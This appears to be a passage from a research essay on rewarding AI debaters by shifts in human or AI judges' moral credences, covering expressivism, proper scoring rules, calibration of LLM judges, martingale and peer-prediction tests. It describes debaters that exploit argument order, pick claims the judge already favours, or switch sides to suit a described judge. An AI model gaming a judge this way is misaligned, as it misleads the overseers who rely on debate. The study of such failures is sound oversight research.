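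Other philosophers who reject moral facts say that people making moral judgements aren't trying to describe such facts. In the simplest version of this view, saying that eating meat is wrong expresses disapproval of eating meat. The view about moral language is called expressivism, the view about the state of mind behind it is called non-cognitivism, and most people who hold one hold both.

Smith argued that desires are too simple to play this part. His argument runs roughly as follows:

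1. Moral judgements vary in certitude, robustness and importance, and each of these can change without the others.
2. According to expressivism, a moral judgement is a desire or something like one.
3. So three separate features of desires have to account for the three ways in which moral judgements vary.
4. Desires have only two features that could help: their strength, and how stable that strength is when new information comes in.
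5. Stability can account for robustness, which leaves strength to account for both certitude and importance.
6. Certitude and importance vary independently, so strength can't account for both, and expressivism fails.

For example, if Mara moderately disapproves of factory farming, we can't tell from the strength of her disapproval whether she is fairly sure it is a small wrong or suspects it is a grave one.

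Smith considered a solution in which valuing something means desiring to desire it. Each of the two desires has a strength, so one strength could represent certitude and the other importance. But the choice of which represents which seems arbitrary. As Lenman summarises the argument, a strong desire to desire would also always defeat a weak one, whereas in ordinary life a faint suspicion about something very important sometimes outweighs near certainty about something minor.

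Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson developed the argument in a 2009 paper and again in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (2012). Their most important addition for reward design is that a credence can't go above 1, whereas desire has no natural maximum, because we can always imagine a person wanting something more. If a moral judgement is a desire, it's unclear what 0.45 is a fraction of. They also observe that people can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that an action is right if and only if it maximises happiness. Comparing a belief with a desire in this way requires a scale that covers both. A developer who trains one model on factual and moral debates together, and gives the same reward for a shift of 0.25 in either, assumes that such a scale exists.

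Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some versions of expressivism have enough structure. He borrows an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". To think that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong is to be for blaming people who do it. Certitude is how strongly a person is for the blaming, and importance is how severe the blame is. Someone who is weakly for severe blame has some suspicion that eating the chicken is very wrong. To give the certitude scale a maximum, Sepielli assigns 1 to being for either blaming or not blaming, just as the probability that something will either happen or not happen is 1. He also argues that expressivists need this structure anyway, to explain what "wrong" means in a sentence like "if eating meat is wrong, so is buying it", which a person can say without disapproving of anything.

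Bykvist and Olson doubt that being for something is the same as being sure. A utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong and still not be for blaming murderers, because she thinks blame does no good. They also think the top of the scale has absurd results, since anyone less than fully for blaming would have to be more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. That is like preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy. They object, too, that a depressed, listless person is less strongly for anything. If a judge's number measured this attitude, a debater could lower it by making the judge feel that nothing matters much.

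According to Staffel (2019), in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism*, expressivists have to find an attitude that comes in degrees and defend rules of rationality for those degrees. One such rule for credences is that confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 1. Debate training relies on this rule whenever it gives one debater a reward of p1 and the other 1 − p1. Attitudes don't obviously follow the rule, because a judge can feel strongly drawn both to blame meat-eaters and to excuse them. Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal ambivalence*, proposes that for non-cognitivists, moral doubt is this kind of conflict. A judge who is badly torn and a judge who has no feelings either way might then both report 0.5, although the next argument could affect them very differently.

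Smith argues against expressivism, not against moral credences. If he is right, moral judgements are probably beliefs and Mara's number is an ordinary credence. MacAskill and colleagues note that leading non-cognitivists also accept that people can be more or less certain of moral claims. But if expressivists are right, it is still unclear whether the differences between her numbers mean anything, and the shift reward depends entirely on those differences.

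### The view after hearing everything

Lenman's own reply to Smith interprets moral credences in a more familiar way. When Mara wonders whether eating meat is wrong, Lenman would say, she is wondering how she would feel about it if she were better informed and cleverer. That is a question about a possible person, so she can have an ordinary credence about the answer even if there are no moral facts. Her 0.20 means that she sees a one-in-five chance that she would disapprove of eating meat after hearing every consideration and thinking them through.

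This account also covers the other three readings. Importance is how strongly the improved Mara would disapprove. How much the actual Mara cares depends mainly on how strongly she wants to act as her improved self would want. Firmness is how stable her 0.20 is over time. When an argument shifts her credence, it has changed her estimate of where all the arguments together would lead her. That endpoint is close to the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell discuss as a target for training.

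Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, defends a similar account and rejects Smith's assumption that expressivists can appeal only to features of desires. A moral judgement could combine a desire to do what a certain kind of adviser would recommend with a belief about what that adviser would recommend, and the belief can supply the certitude.

This reading requires a description of the improved judge that contains no moral terms. "Fully informed and clever" will do, but "fair" won't, because people disagree about what counts as fair. The actual judge must also accept the improved one as an authority, and Ridge doubts that everyone would. Knowing everything might make a person jaded. The Muggletonians, a religious sect that held reason and knowledge to be harmful, might have taken their fully informed selves for something like Satan.

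Even a judge who accepts the authority can doubt that it is always right. MacAskill and colleagues object that Lenman's account covers only empirical uncertainty about what the improved self would think. Mara could be sure what her improved self would think and still wonder whether it would be correct. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), discusses a version of this objection from Andy Egan, that it seems coherent to think a belief might survive ideal reflection and still be mistaken. Simon Blackburn answers that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement, so no false belief would survive. Beddor points out that this is circular, because it relies on moral error to explain improvement when improvement was supposed to explain moral error.

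Ridge answered in 2003 that the difficulty affects only a person's confidence in their own standard, not everyday judgements about whether something is good or bad. That seems enough for most debates about meat. He later tried to cover the remaining cases by making certitude depend partly on how strongly the person desires to follow the adviser, compared with their other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love, or wanting an ice cream more than before, would then make a person less sure of their moral views.

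Another objection is that there may be no single view that Mara would reach, because it could depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. If every argument had a fixed weight, the order wouldn't matter. Mara starts at −1.39 in log-odds. If an argument about suffering adds 2 and an argument about farmers' livelihoods subtracts 1, she ends at −0.39, a credence of 0.40, whichever she hears first.

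But a moral argument can also change how a person weighs the next one. After hearing about the suffering, Mara might regard the argument about livelihoods as an excuse, so that it subtracts only 0.2 and she ends at 0.60. If she hears about the livelihoods first, the argument about suffering might strike her as sentimental and add only 0.5, which leaves her at 0.13. The view she would hold after hearing both arguments then depends on their order, so a credence about that view has no definite subject unless the order is specified.

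Some of these order effects would disappear if the judge could hear all the arguments again when rested. The effects that matter are those that persist because an early argument changed her standards. Her credence could instead mean the share of possible orders in which she ends up disapproving, but somebody would have to decide which orders count. Or developers could count only the conclusions she would reach in every order, but this would leave some contested questions without an answer.

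Debaters can exploit the order of arguments in any case, as Wells and colleagues' critic did by saving its attack for its last speech. In mathematics, we can find the judge's mistakes by checking against the right answers, but we have no comparable way to tell whether Mara's 0.60 or her 0.13 is the mistake.

### What a verdict needs

Rewarding the verdict assumes less about the judge's number than rewarding the shift does. Suppose expressivists are right and Mara's attitudes have an order but no meaningful distances. The squares of her numbers would then describe her equally well. If one argument takes a judge from 0.20 to 0.45 and another takes a judge from 0.70 to 0.90, the first earns more under the shift reward, 0.25 against 0.20. After squaring, the shifts are 0.16 and 0.32, so the second earns more. The verdicts stay the same, provided that the dividing line is squared too, from 0.5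 to 0.25, because a verdict needs only a point at which the judge favours both sides equally. This is a good reason for anyone who accepts expressivism but not Sepielli's scale to prefer the verdict reward.

A verdict still doesn't show which of the four things the judge is reporting. The default rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend for acting under moral uncertainty is to weight the strength of the reasons on each view by how likely that view is to be true. Suppose eating chicken has a value of 1 for Mara if it is permissible and −10 if it is a grave wrong. If her credence that it is wrong is 0.20, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, so she should refrain. If the wrong is only as bad as dropping litter, with a value of −1, the expected value is +0.6 and she can go ahead.

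If Mara takes the verdict to be about what she should do, the debater who persuades her that factory farming would be a grave wrong if it were wrong at all wins the debate, even though her credence that it is wrong is still 0.20. The credence at which she changes sides has dropped from 0.5 to 1/11, and no one could tell this from the verdict.

The threshold can also produce verdicts that contradict each other. Suppose a judge is certain that exactly one of three positions is right: that people may eat any meat, only meat from well-kept animals, or none. If the judge gives each a credence of one third and hears a separate debate on each, it will reject all three while being certain that one is correct. This problem is related to the lottery paradox. In *Three Puzzles about Lotteries* (2020), Staffel explains that if rational belief is just credence above some threshold, then either people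 can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs or they can't rationally believe anything short of a certainty. A verdict might instead express a belief that doesn't reduce to a credence, a possibility that Beddor leaves open.

The order of the arguments matters at least as much as before. Mara ends at 0.60 if she hears about the suffering first and at 0.13 if she hears about the livelihoods first. Switching from the first order to the second lowers the debater's reward by 0.47 if the reward is the final credence, and eliminates it if the reward is the verdict.

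## Calibration when there is no answer key

A judge is calibrated if their credences match how often the claims are true, so that 80% of the claims they hold at 0.8 are true. Checking this requires many claims whose truth somebody knows. The table shows how an imaginary judge did on 200 such claims.

| Stated credence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
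| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 43 | 86% |

This judge is calibrated except near certainty, where they are overconfident. Researchers often summarise such a table by its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated credence and the share of claims that are true, weighted by the number of claims in each row. Three of the gaps are zero and the fourth is 0.12, so the error is 0.03.

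A calibrated judge can still be useless. Since 123 of the 200 claims are true, a judge who gave every claim a probability of 0.615 would have a calibration error of zero, but no debater could change their answer.

### Paying judges to report what they believe

Judges also need a reason to report their real credence. A proper scoring rule provides one because it pays judges in such a way that they expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, the judge's score is the logarithm of the credence they gave to the answer that turned out to be right. This score is separate from the debaters' reward.

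Suppose a judge's real credence in a claim is 0.7. The table shows what they can expect from different reports, using base-2 logarithms.

| Report | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.91 |
| 0.70 | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 0.80 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.92 |
| 0.90 | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
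| 0.99 | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

The honest report has the highest expected score for any real credence p. The expected score of a report q is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting its slope with respect to q to zero gives q = p.

More obvious reward rules don't work. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.7 in an answer. If the judge's reward were its reported credence in the right answer, reporting q would give it 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so the judge should claim to be certain. Rewarding correct verdicts also fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the report falls, so the judge would receive the same reward for reporting 0.51 as for reporting 0.99.

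Michael and colleagues scored judges in their short-story debates by the logarithmic rule and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round a judge asked for. They ranked judges on a leaderboard by average score but paid them by the hour. The judges of human debates were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, against 0.17 after human consultancies. But they were overconfident near certainty, and were right only 88% of the time when they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%.

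A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was a less well-calibrated judge. When they asked it for a probability, its answers were overconfident and bunched near 0 and 1. They then fine-tuned it on human judgments and measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, instead of asking for a number. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on debates it had not trained on.

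Newer models are still overconfident, to very different degrees. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 14 models, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes AI judges as systematically more confident than their accuracy supports. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester at 0.105. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

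Those models were rating their own answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had models judge whether another model's answers were correct, on eight kinds of task from arithmetic to summarising. Eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving a probability of 0.5 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, only slightly better than 0.25.

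### When incentives distort the report

Even a payment that is proper in theory can make people less honest. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one and asked them to report it, so the researchers could recognise every false report.

A student who reported a probability q that the urn was red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue, so an honest report gave the best chance of winning. If the true chance of red was 0.8, reporting 0.8 won 96% of the time on red and 36% on blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 won 91% of the time on red and 51% on blue, or 83% overall. Many people seem to prefer the second report because it lowers their chance on red only slightly and raises their chance on blue much more.

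When Danz and colleagues told students only that honesty would maximise their chances of winning, 21.7% of reports were false, compared with 41.5% when the students could also see the chances of winning attached to each report. When the true probability was not 0.5, the rates were 20.3% and 52.8%, and the false reports leaned towards 0.5. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the same data and confirms this lean. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that elaborate payments don't always produce better reports online than simply asking.

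This kind of hedging would shrink the shift reward. If Mara moved each of her reports a third of the way towards 0.5, her 0.20 would become 0.30 and her 0.45 would become 0.47. The debater would earn 0.17 instead of 0.25, but the verdict would stay the same. Michael and colleagues showed their judges a chart of the score they would get if either answer was right, much like the display that encouraged false reports in Pittsburgh. Their judges of human debates were underconfident when they reported less than 90% confidence. Hedging would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary caution after hearing two skilled debaters.

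### Why moral claims need other tests

None of these methods can be applied directly to Mara's 0.45, because scoring it requires knowing whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Developers could instead score her against something observable, such as a majority vote of moral philosophers, but she would then score best by reporting the probability that the majority will vote that it is wrong. Even if she were sure it is wrong, she would report 0.1 if she thought there was only a 10% chance of that vote.

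Fine-tuning an AI judge on people's moral verdicts has the same drawback. The model might learn to predict those verdicts very well, but its probabilities would be calibrated only as predictions of what people say. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on ethical issues, or with judges who start with strong views.

Developers can still check whether a judge's credences fit together over time and fit with what other judges report. These checks are weaker than an answer key, and each misses different mistakes.

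### Changes of mind that the judge could have predicted

If Mara's credence is 0.20 today and she knows that tomorrow's debate will raise it to 0.45, it should already be 0.45. She may not have heard the argument yet, but she knows it exists and that she will find it convincing. If she instead thinks the debate is equally likely to leave her at 0.10 or 0.30, her expected future credence is 0.20 and she has nothing to correct. This is the martingale property, which allows a rational person to expect to change their mind as long as the changes they expect average out to zero.

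The property holds even when only one side speaks. A judge who knows that a consultant would have argued for the assigned side regardless should allow for that, and should become less confident in that side if the argument is weaker than expected. Before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge who starts at 0.5 and predictably moves towards the consultant's side is giving the argument too much weight, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answers.

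Developers can run the same test on moral debates. If judges' credences move by 0.05 on average towards whichever side speaks last, the judges should have discounted the last speech. But the debates must be a fair sample of those the judges expected. If developers pick only debates in which the case against meat is unusually good, even a perfectly rational judge will move towards that side on average.

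He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure for AI models. They collect a model's credences before and after it reasons about many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in credence = β₁ × prior credence + β₀ + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the prior does not predict the direction of the change. A positive slope means that credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high credences tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

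The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step alone or debated a copy of itself. Some instructions asked for critical thinking, while others told the model to stick to its prior. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the credence expressed at each stage.

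When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and kind of question had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Under the same instructions, every model was more entrenched on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting. A score of 0.103 means that a credence starting at 0.90 moves up by about 0.07 more than one starting at 0.20. The score applies to each step of the reasoning, so the effect can build up.

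Debate gave weaker evidence of entrenchment. On r/ChangeMyView, 17 of the 18 debate scores were positive, but only four were statistically significant. None of the forecasting scores were significant. Debate may reduce entrenchment, or there may have been too little data to detect it. This test is much closer to moral questions than the short-story debates are, but it measured beliefs expressed in AI models' reasoning, not human judges' stated credences.

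He et al. also checked whether the score predicts accuracy. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with worse forecasts. A score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, slightly better than always answering 0.5, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than always answering 0.5. They could not establish the link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable, and r/ChangeMyView has no answers to check against.

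The link may not extend to moral questions. If a forecaster puts many events at 0.2 and 40% of them happen, the news will gradually push those forecasts up by 0.2 on average. The forecaster's poor calibration therefore shows up as a predictable change, even before the outcomes are known. This works because evidence about events tends to favour what happens. If Mara's 0.20 is too low, better arguments may pull her upwards in the same way, but only if moral arguments tend to favour the truth and she can recognise when they do, which the test was supposed to help establish.

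### Unearned shifts from noisy reports

A judge with no fixed number in mind might report 0.20 confidence on Monday and 0.30 on Tuesday without having thought about the question in between. Because of this noise, an unusually low first report is more likely to be too low than too high, so the second tends to be higher. For the same reason, an unusually high first report tends to be followed by a lower one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

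Suppose judges' real credences average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each report adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variance is 0.04 for the real credences and 0.01 for the noise, so a fifth of the variance in first reports is noise. Judges who report 0.20 are 0.30 below the average. On average, a fifth of that gap, or 0.06, is noise, so their real credences average 0.26.

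If these judges then watch a debate that changes nobody's mind, their final reports will also average 0.26. The debater arguing for the claim earns 0.06 without persuading anyone, but loses 0.06 on judges who first reported 0.80. So whichever side is initially unpopular gets an unearned reward. If Mara belongs to the first set of judges, we would expect nearly a quarter of her 0.25 shift from noise alone. Reports regress towards the group's average, so in a group that initially averaged 0.25, a report of 0.20 would rise by only about 0.01.

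When the developers assign the sides, this noise cancels out of the comparison between arguments, as the prior does. But if the debater picks a side after seeing the judge's first report, rewarding the signed shift trains it to pick whichever side the judge rated unusually low. The noise can also distort comparisons between debaters, since a debater that happened to defend unpopular claims would look more persuasive than it was.

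Developers could ask Mara for her prior credence twice, a day or two apart, and use one answer to choose or group the debates and the other to calculate the shift. Noise in the answer used to choose or group the debates then has no effect on the reward, unless Mara is just repeating her earlier answer from memory.

The same noise affects the Martingale Score. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the noise gives a perfectly rational agent a slope of −σ²/(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the real credences and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the example, the slope is −0.2. In the paper's simulation, a rational agent with noisy reports scored −0.035, which looks like overreaction. When the agent's earlier report was used to correct for the noise, the score was 0.002.

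He and colleagues made no such correction. If GPT-4o's errors in reading the models' beliefs were independent from one stage to the next, the models were more entrenched than the published scores suggest. Akke and colleagues, who did make the correction, found that five models choosing chemistry and biology experiments overreacted to new data. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the task, and developers can't assume that an AI judge will underreact on moral questions because it underreacted elsewhere.

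### Changing one's mind without becoming surer

A judge can also go back and forth too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is a person's credence. This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. The paper shows that, for a rational person, the expected sum of squared changes in credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep making large changes should, on average, be becoming more certain.

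The table follows a judge who moves from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and to 0.8 again.

| Step | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The judge has moved three times as much as the gain in certainty would justify. A rational judge could still do this, because the rule holds only on average. A rational judge at 0.5 might have equal chances of moving to 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.8, the judge might have a 60% chance of becoming certain and a 40% chance of falling back to 0.5, which averages 0.8 as it should. This judge would follow the path in the table one time in ten (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). On average, movement on the other paths falls short of the gain in certainty by enough to make up the difference.

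The rule follows from the martingale property. For a single step from p0 to p1, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as:

(p1 − p0)² − [p0(1 − p0) − p1(1 − p1)] = (2p0 − 1)(p0 − p1)

The first factor on the right is fixed before the debate, and the second averages zero if the judge's changes are unpredictable, so their product also averages zero. But when p0 = 0.5, the first factor is zero and the test can't detect any mistake. A judge who started every debate at 0.5 and always ended at 0.75 would pass. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges started very close to 0.5, so the researchers would have learned almost nothing from applying the test to the judges' first and last reports.

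It takes a lot of movement to show that one person is irrational from a single path of beliefs. For someone who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, Augenblick and Rabin show that total squared movement above about 2.07 is enough to reject rationality with 95% confidence. If each swing adds 0.09, that takes 23 swings. A developer therefore needs many debates, and even then learns only about the judges as a group or about one judge's general habits.

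The test does detect familiar biases when it is applied to averages. People who overreact to new information, or forget what they knew before, change their beliefs too much. Those who underreact, or interpret everything as support for their existing view, tend to change them too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in their beliefs than the fall in uncertainty would justify. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) surveyed Americans' wage expectations and found movement equal to 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Its simulations suggest that noise in the answers can't explain all of the excess. But noise does inflate the result by twice its variance at every step, and people's opinions on moral questions may well be noisier than their wage expectations.

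A group of judges can also pass if their mistakes cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Judges who do both could change their confidence by roughly the right amount overall, yet a debater rewarded for those changes might do better with several weak points than with one strong one.

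### Comparing judges with each other

Peer prediction replaces the missing answer with other people's answers. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted, plus a separate amount for predicting well.

For example, suppose 40 out of 100 judges say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and the average prediction was that 25% would. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) Each of the 40 scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. Each of the other 60 scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, because the average prediction for their answer was 75%.

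This method rewards honesty even if judges try to guess which answer will be surprisingly popular, because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A judge who finds factory farming wrong has one more reason than a judge who accepts it to believe that the view is common. To that judge, most people seem to underestimate the view's popularity, so the judge should expect the honest answer to do surprisingly well.

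The guarantee depends on many judges sharing the same background assumptions, and on the other judges being honest too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train a model, notes that it can fail with groups of three and that a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 can carry an unlimited penalty. If all the answers in a group collapse onto one option, they can still earn a generous score as long as the predictions vary. A developer using a handful of judges for each debate would have little protection.

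*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related reward to AI models. The reward for an answer is how much reading it increases the log-probability that an expert model gives to another participant's answer. If the expert's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This resembles rewarding a debater for shifting a judge's credence, except that the expert is predicting an answer that another participant has actually given.

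Peer prediction can discourage Mara from exaggerating her doubts to please the researchers, but it doesn't measure whether her honest opinion is a good one. If nearly all the judges grew up eating meat and share a bias in its favour, each can be paid for reporting that bias truthfully. The payments are also least informative about a judge with an unusual moral insight that nobody else's answers reflect.

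### Asking the judge again later

The developers could also use Mara's later view as a substitute for an answer. Suppose judges who end a debate at 0.45 average 0.30 when the developers ask again a month later. Those judges moved too far on the day, or at least further than they could sustain. A debater that relies on a stunt or on the judge's mood might do well immediately and badly a month later, so basing the reward on the later view would discourage such tactics.

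But people also forget good arguments. Mara might slip back to 0.30 because the effect of the stunt wore off, or because all her friends eat meat and she can no longer remember what persuaded her. The later report is a better measure only if she has had a chance to go over the arguments again.

Further debate, with new debaters and the strongest replies they can find, is therefore more useful than delay alone. It also better fits Lenman's reading of a moral credence as an estimate of what a better-informed Mara would think. Developers could test the order effects described earlier by having half of a group of similar judges hear first about the chickens' suffering and the other half hear first about the farmers' livelihoods. If the two halves reach similar credences after several more debates, the order did no lasting harm. If one half stays near 0.60 and the other near 0.13, developers will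 know that a single debate can have a lasting effect on a judge's view, but not which view is mistaken.

The developers could also apply the logarithmic rule here by asking Mara, at the end of the debate, for the probability that she will call factory farming wrong after five more debates, then scoring her forecast after those debates. This prediction has an answer, but Mara controls it. If she gives a high probability, she can improve her score by voting to match it, and even without a payment she may want to look consistent. If she does vote sincerely, the later debates can still mislead her.

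### Borrowing calibration from facts

Debates about meat involve many factual claims, such as how long a broiler chicken lives or how many a typical household eats. Developers could test Mara's calibration on those claims to learn whether she tends to say 0.95 when she should say 0.80, and whether confident delivery sways her when she can't check a claim. They could then use the results to correct her moral credences.

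Applying the correction to moral claims is much riskier. Temperature scaling, a common method for AI judges, divides a credence's log-odds by a constant. If Mara's factual credences were too extreme by a factor of two, the method would turn her moral credences of 0.20 and 0.45 into 0.33 and 0.47, shrinking her shift from 0.25 to 0.14. Ines's fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would shrink only slightly, becoming a fall from 0.75 to 0.67. Verdicts would stay the same because 0.5 doesn't move, but a debater's reward for persuading Mara would be much smaller relative to what it loses on Ines. If Mara is overconfident about chickens but not about morality, the correction introduces a new error.

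Corrections of this kind often fail even when carried from one factual task to another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with the eight small judges, fitting the corrections on one kind of task and applying them to another. Temperature scaling made the Brier score worse in 13% of cases, and Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible method, made it worse in 34%. Fitting the temperature on 16 answered questions from the new task lowered the failure rate to 9%, but nobody can supply even that many answers for moral questions.

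Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction method is guaranteed to work on a new task without answers from that task or some assumption about it. A judge could give the same credences to the same new questions in two possible worlds, one where a quarter of the claims are true and one where three quarters are. A correction that uses only the credences must produce the same number in both worlds, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Anyone who corrects Mara's moral credences using a correction learned from her factual ones assumes that she makes the same mistakes about both.

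### A coherent judge with a bad moral view

A judge can pass every one of these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose a magistrate in a slave-owning town initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that slavery is wrong. He hears many debates, never knowing which way the next one will move him, and happens to find the slaveholders' arguments stronger. He ends at 0.05. His opinion did not swing back and forth, and he became much surer as it moved. His neighbours, answering honestly, report much the same view. He holds the same view a year later, after hearing more debates, and his forecasts of the price of cotton are perfectly calibrated. A debater that had argued for slavery throughout would have earned a total signed shift of 0.45 from him.

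A judge who never updates also passes most of the tests. If the magistrate had started at 0.05 and stayed there whatever anyone said, his average change would have been zero, his squared movement would have matched the fall in his uncertainty, both being zero, and his later opinion would have agreed with his earlier one.

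## When each reward favours safe or extreme positions

A debater can choose convenient things to argue even when the judge has excellent credences. The final credence and the signed shift train the same behaviour only if the developers fix the question, the side and the judge in advance. Suppose instead that a debater may defend any one of three claims and can predict fairly well how far it could move the judge on each.

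| Claim | Credence before | Expected credence after | Signed shift | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to keep hens in cages too small to turn round in | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| It is wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.41 |
| It is wrong to keep pets | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +1.35 |

Under the final-credence reward, the debater earns the most by talking about hens. The verdict reward is 1 for both hens and chicken if the judge's final credence is exactly what the debater expects, but judges aren't that predictable. If final credences vary around the expected ones with a standard deviation of 0.15, the debater wins almost every debate about hens, three in four about chicken and one in eleven about pets. Hens are therefore the safest choice under the verdict reward, although the judge learns almost nothing from the debate. Under the signed-shift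 reward, the debater earns ten times as much for pets as for hens.

The preference for pets depends on how strong each argument is, though. In log-odds, the case against keeping pets is more than three times as strong as the case against eating chicken. If every argument instead added 1 to the judge's log-odds, the judge's confidence would rise from 0.90 to 0.96, from 0.50 to 0.73 or from 0.10 to 0.23. The signed shift would then be largest for the middle claim, and the shift in log-odds would be the same for all three. So a debater rewarded for the shift has a reason to defend extreme claims only if it can move judges unusually far on them.

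A debater arguing against keeping pets may well shift a judge's confidence a long way. Few people have heard a serious argument for that position, so the first good one could teach them a lot. But they haven't heard the replies either, so a clever bad argument might move them just as far.

When told to win, language models already tend to choose the side the judge is likely to favour. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested models on moral questions and found that they often changed sides to suit a judge who had been described to them, but rarely changed sides without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one. The researchers only instructed the models to convince the judge and didn't train them on a reward.

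A debater could also have gained more from choosing the right side than from arguing well, because the actual judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time across repeated debates, whoever was defending it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this. Some questions, such as whether a web developer should disable all privacy settings to make money from the data, also had fairly obvious answers, so one side may have had better arguments.

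When a debater chooses to defend the wrong answer, having an opponent reduces the harm to the judge's accuracy, at least on questions of fact. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debates with consultancies, which have no opponent, when an AI system chose which answer to defend. Judges were more accurate when it chose the right answer, but the difference was smaller in debates.

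Developers can remove this incentive by assigning sides at random. The debater then can't influence p0, so it again makes no difference whether the reward is based on the final credence or the shift. But this makes debaters spend about half their time defending things they may not believe. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue partly to avoid training a system to deceive. Elasky and colleagues also avoided assigned sides. In their protocol, one model proposes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and both can win or both can lose.

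This works for programming because the problem determines what counts as a solution. But if the developers asked only for a moral claim about animals, the proposer could pick the claim about hens, the critic could agree, and both would win an unnecessary debate.

### Wording, judges and ceilings

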